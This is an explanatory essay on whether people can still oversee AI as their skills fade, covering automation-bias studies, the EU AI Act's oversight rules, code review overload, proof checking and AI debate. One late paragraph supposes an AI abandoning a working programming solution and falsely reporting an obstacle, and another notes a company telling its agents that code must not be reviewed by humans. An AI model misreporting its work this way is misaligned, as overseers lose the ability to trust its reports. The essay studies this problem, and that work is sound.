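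Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than running a plant normally, because something has already gone wrong. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. Someone who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again, and then can't tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. They also don't know what state the plant is in. Operators who controlled plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

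After about half an hour, people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Companies install the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator does. Bainbridge calls overseeing it "an impossible task" because the operator can't check those decisions one by one and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

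Bainbridge also reports a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand, and that later operators would never gain those skills. The suggested remedies were practice on simulators or a short period of manual control in every shift. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

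The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, applies the argument to AI. It argues that as AI gets better, people hand over more work, practise less and catch fewer errors. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become less able to notice what a contract has left out. The article recommends that knowledge workers regularly practise without AI, and that rules require overseers to demonstrate they can override it. It says the real test is whether overseers could still do the job alone, and claims that many could not, but gives no figures.

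Its figures on AI suggest that passing this test would not be enough. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts get about 65% right and the leading AI model about 94%. If their mistakes are unrelated, then when only one of them is right, it is the AI about eight times out of nine. Even an expert who has kept all their skill would therefore make the results much worse by overruling the AI whenever the two disagree.

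### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of July 2026, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

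The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this requirement.

These duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

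Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns the design of the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to competent, trained people, but neither article requires those people to keep practising the task themselves. A hospital could appoint an excellent radiologist in 2028 who then reads hardly any scans without AI for the next five years. The law would then protect patients only if somebody noticed that the radiologist's competence had declined.

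### Five steps of oversight

Whether the radiologist needs that practice depends on what overseeing the AI involves. The table divides oversight into five steps, using the example of a choir director who has AI arrange a song.

| Step | What the director does | Does it take the ability to arrange music? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Specifies the number of parts and how high the sopranos can sing | No, but it takes knowledge of the choir |
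| Noticing a problem | Hears that a chord in bar 12 sounds odd | Not fully; a good ear may be enough |
| Judging the answer | Decides whether the chord is a mistake or a bold choice | Often |
| Correcting it | Rewrites the bar, or asks the AI for another version | Yes for rewriting, much less for asking again |
| Taking over | Writes the arrangement without AI | Yes |

Bainbridge's argument is strongest for taking over, which means performing unaided under bad conditions. The pilots and colonoscopists discussed earlier have to be able to do this because a computer can fail in mid-flight or a clinic can lose its AI system. If nobody will ever need to take over, as with a calculator that costs a few dollars to replace, the argument depends on noticing and judging. Most experiments on people checking AI test these two steps.

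### Doctors who got wrong advice

In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, Jussupow and colleagues (2020) asked 47 medical students and junior doctors to decide from CT scans whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease. Each participant judged one case alone, one with correct advice and one with incorrect advice. They believed the advice came from an AI system that was right 90% of the time. The scan and the measurements on the screen always pointed to the correct diagnosis.

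Without advice, 77% diagnosed the patient correctly. This rose to 90% with correct advice and fell to 55% with incorrect advice. If people responded the same way to a tool that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 87% of cases right. By the same arithmetic, advice would do more good than harm as long as it was right more than about 61% of the time.

The participants thought aloud, which made it possible to see where their checking failed. Of the 44 who saw the wrong advice, 36 had first reached the correct diagnosis, but only 24 gave it as their final answer. At least a dozen people therefore had the skill to diagnose the case correctly but changed their answer after noticing that the AI disagreed. Some trusted the AI more than themselves, and others reinterpreted the evidence to fit its answer. One participant who had seen several signs of the disease settled on a milder diagnosis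 that the AI's advice did not rule out.

Jussupow and colleagues also tested 12 radiologists with an average of nine years' experience. After wrong advice, they did not do significantly better than the novices. The radiologists used the scan more in forming their first opinion, but they also ignored correct advice more often. Twelve people are too few to rule out a substantial benefit from experience.

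*Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?* describes a larger experiment that did find a difference. In it, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal or emergency medicine diagnosed chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. When the advice was wrong, 27% of the radiologists and 41% of the other doctors gave an incorrect diagnosis. Some of that gap presumably reflects how well each group reads X-rays without advice.

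### People who stop checking

People sometimes have the skill they need and don't use it. In their 2026 paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people short reasoning problems that tempt them towards a wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

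In the first experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot set up to give the tempting wrong answer on some problems. They consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people solved 71% of the problems when the chatbot had the right answer and 31% when it had the wrong one, compared with about 46% for people without a chatbot. People still followed wrong answers in later experiments, including one that paid them for correct answers and gave them feedback after each problem. The three experiments had more than 1,300 participants in total, according to Wharton (2026).

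Most of these people could surely have added $1.10 and 10 cents. As with the students who trusted a rigged calculator, the main problem was that they didn't check. Advice may also hide people's ignorance from them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who get AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

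Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people check an AI tool's answers less as the tool gets better. In a simplified version of the argument, a person who checks always finds the right answer, but checking is worth the effort only if the tool is wrong more than 10% of the time. If the tool is right 85% of the time, the person checks, and every final answer is correct. With a better tool that is right 95% of the time, the person doesn't check, and 5% of the final answers are wrong.

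To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability, which a skills survey had already measured. Some recruiters had no AI tool, while others had one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent less time on the applications, followed its recommendations more automatically, and were less accurate than those with the 75% tool.

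That last result is fragile. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that it depends on a score combining each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Collins calculates that recruiters made the right decision at about the same rate in all three conditions: 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the better one. The instructions also praised the better tool more, so the wording could have influenced recruiters as much as the tool's accuracy did.

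Collins draws the opposite lesson from the experiment. The recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted everything the better tool recommended. In the simplified argument, checking always finds the right answer, but these recruiters, working alone, were less accurate than either tool. Paying more attention would not have helped them much, because they were not good enough at the task to tell when the tool was wrong.

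### More output than people can review

An overseer also needs time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told the engineers to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before anyone merges them.

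| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed and commented on | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many changes to handle. In early 2025, about 11 in 100 pull requests went without human review. Applying the later share to the later total gives about nine times as many unreviewed pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment.

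Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. AI reviewers may have caught the errors that people no longer looked for, or many of the old reviews may have caught little. He and colleagues warn that reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects and doesn't show whether the code is getting harder to maintain. Programmers also learn about one another's code by reviewing it, so reviewing less could leave them less able to judge later changes.

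AI review has not clearly relieved the pressure on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who had adopted AI review did not find it easier to keep up with reviews. StrongDM, a software company, tells its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

### When checking is easier than doing

One argument for worrying less about lost skill is that some answers are far easier to check than to find. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 works.

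Mathematicians can now have a machine check entire proofs. The program Lean checks proofs written in its own formal language and accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules. People can rely on the result without understanding the proof or knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, with proofs that Lean checked. People had first translated the problems into Lean's language by hand.

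However, Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. For the whole numbers from 0 upwards, Lean's ordinary subtraction gives 3 − 5 = 0, because there are no negative numbers in that system. Someone who forgets this can write a theorem that looks like a familiar claim but means something else, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though this is much less work than checking a long proof.

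The same problem arises outside mathematics. A program that calculates drug doses might provably meet a specification that fails to mention children. Of the five steps, proof checking automates much of judging the answer but leaves setting the task to people. Most work can't be checked this way, because nobody can write a formal statement of what makes a portrait a good likeness or a contract wise.

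### Critics, debates and explanations

When an AI system's work can't be proved correct, other AI systems might still help people judge it. One system can point out flaws in another's work, or two can argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than either. The hope is that good objections are easier to recognise than to think of.

Debate works fairly well in some conditions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested it by having AI models argue over questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. This setup suits non-experts because the judges could have understood the stories if they had been able to read them.

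*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker AI models as judges and a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had all the information but less ability than the debaters, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. An amateur judging expert work is often in the same position as this judge.

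Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an August 2026 study by Orson Xu and colleagues that tested AI advice on skin diseases. In one part, 623 people without medical training tried to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous cancer, from harmless moles. The AI correctly classified 10 of the 12 pictures each person saw. Its advice raised their accuracy from about 70% to 76%, but they would have done better by always agreeing with it.

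Some people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Answer with a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not they should have. Bainbridge had recommended that a computer under human supervision reach its decisions in a way people can follow. These explanations were easy to follow, but people without medical knowledge had nothing to compare them with. Xu writes in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

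Wrong AI advice hardly changed the accuracy of 153 primary care doctors in the study, but they had little accuracy to lose. They had a harder task, naming a disease from a picture, and without AI their first choice was correct only about 12% of the time. The result is therefore weaker evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice than it looks. A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. The doctors also deferred to the AI, and did so more when they saw its answer before forming their own opinion.

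Overseers also need to notice poor work that contains no obvious error. Suppose an AI system abandons a working solution to a programming problem and reports that an obstacle made the task impossible. To notice this, an overseer would need to know that the solution was working and the obstacle wasn't real. Someone unfamiliar with the task would find the report believable.

People can oversee an AI with less knowledge of each piece of work if they compare its results on similar tasks, because an unexplained drop in scores can reveal a problem even if nobody follows the details. But someone still has to design the tasks and decide what counts as completing them.

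### Does amateur skill matter for oversight?

The AI Act's formal overseers are mostly professionals, who need professional skill. Painting as a hobby won't help a radiologist read a CT scan. Amateurs matter to this kind of oversight mainly because some of them later become the professionals who do it.

But a lot of AI output never reaches a professional. The people in the skin study were doing what patients now do at home, and people who use AI to check a tax calculation or plan a mountain walk are the only ones overseeing its output. Amateurs also check work that other people depend on. Unpaid volunteers review many of the changes to open source programs that companies use, and other volunteers remove errors from Wikipedia. If AI discourages these people from practising, as it discouraged some volunteers who decompiled video games, no employer is responsible for replacing them.

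It is less clear how much skill such overseers need. In the rigged-calculator experiments, students with better numeracy caught more errors, and basic arithmetic was enough to catch the worst ones. The medical students in Xu and colleagues' study had years of training and still deferred to the AI more than the doctors did. Modest skill may therefore be enough to notice gross errors but not plausible ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether hobbyists catch more of AI's mistakes than people who have never practised the skill, though researchers could easily do so by asking amateur choir singers and non-singers to find the wrong notes in AI-made arrangements.
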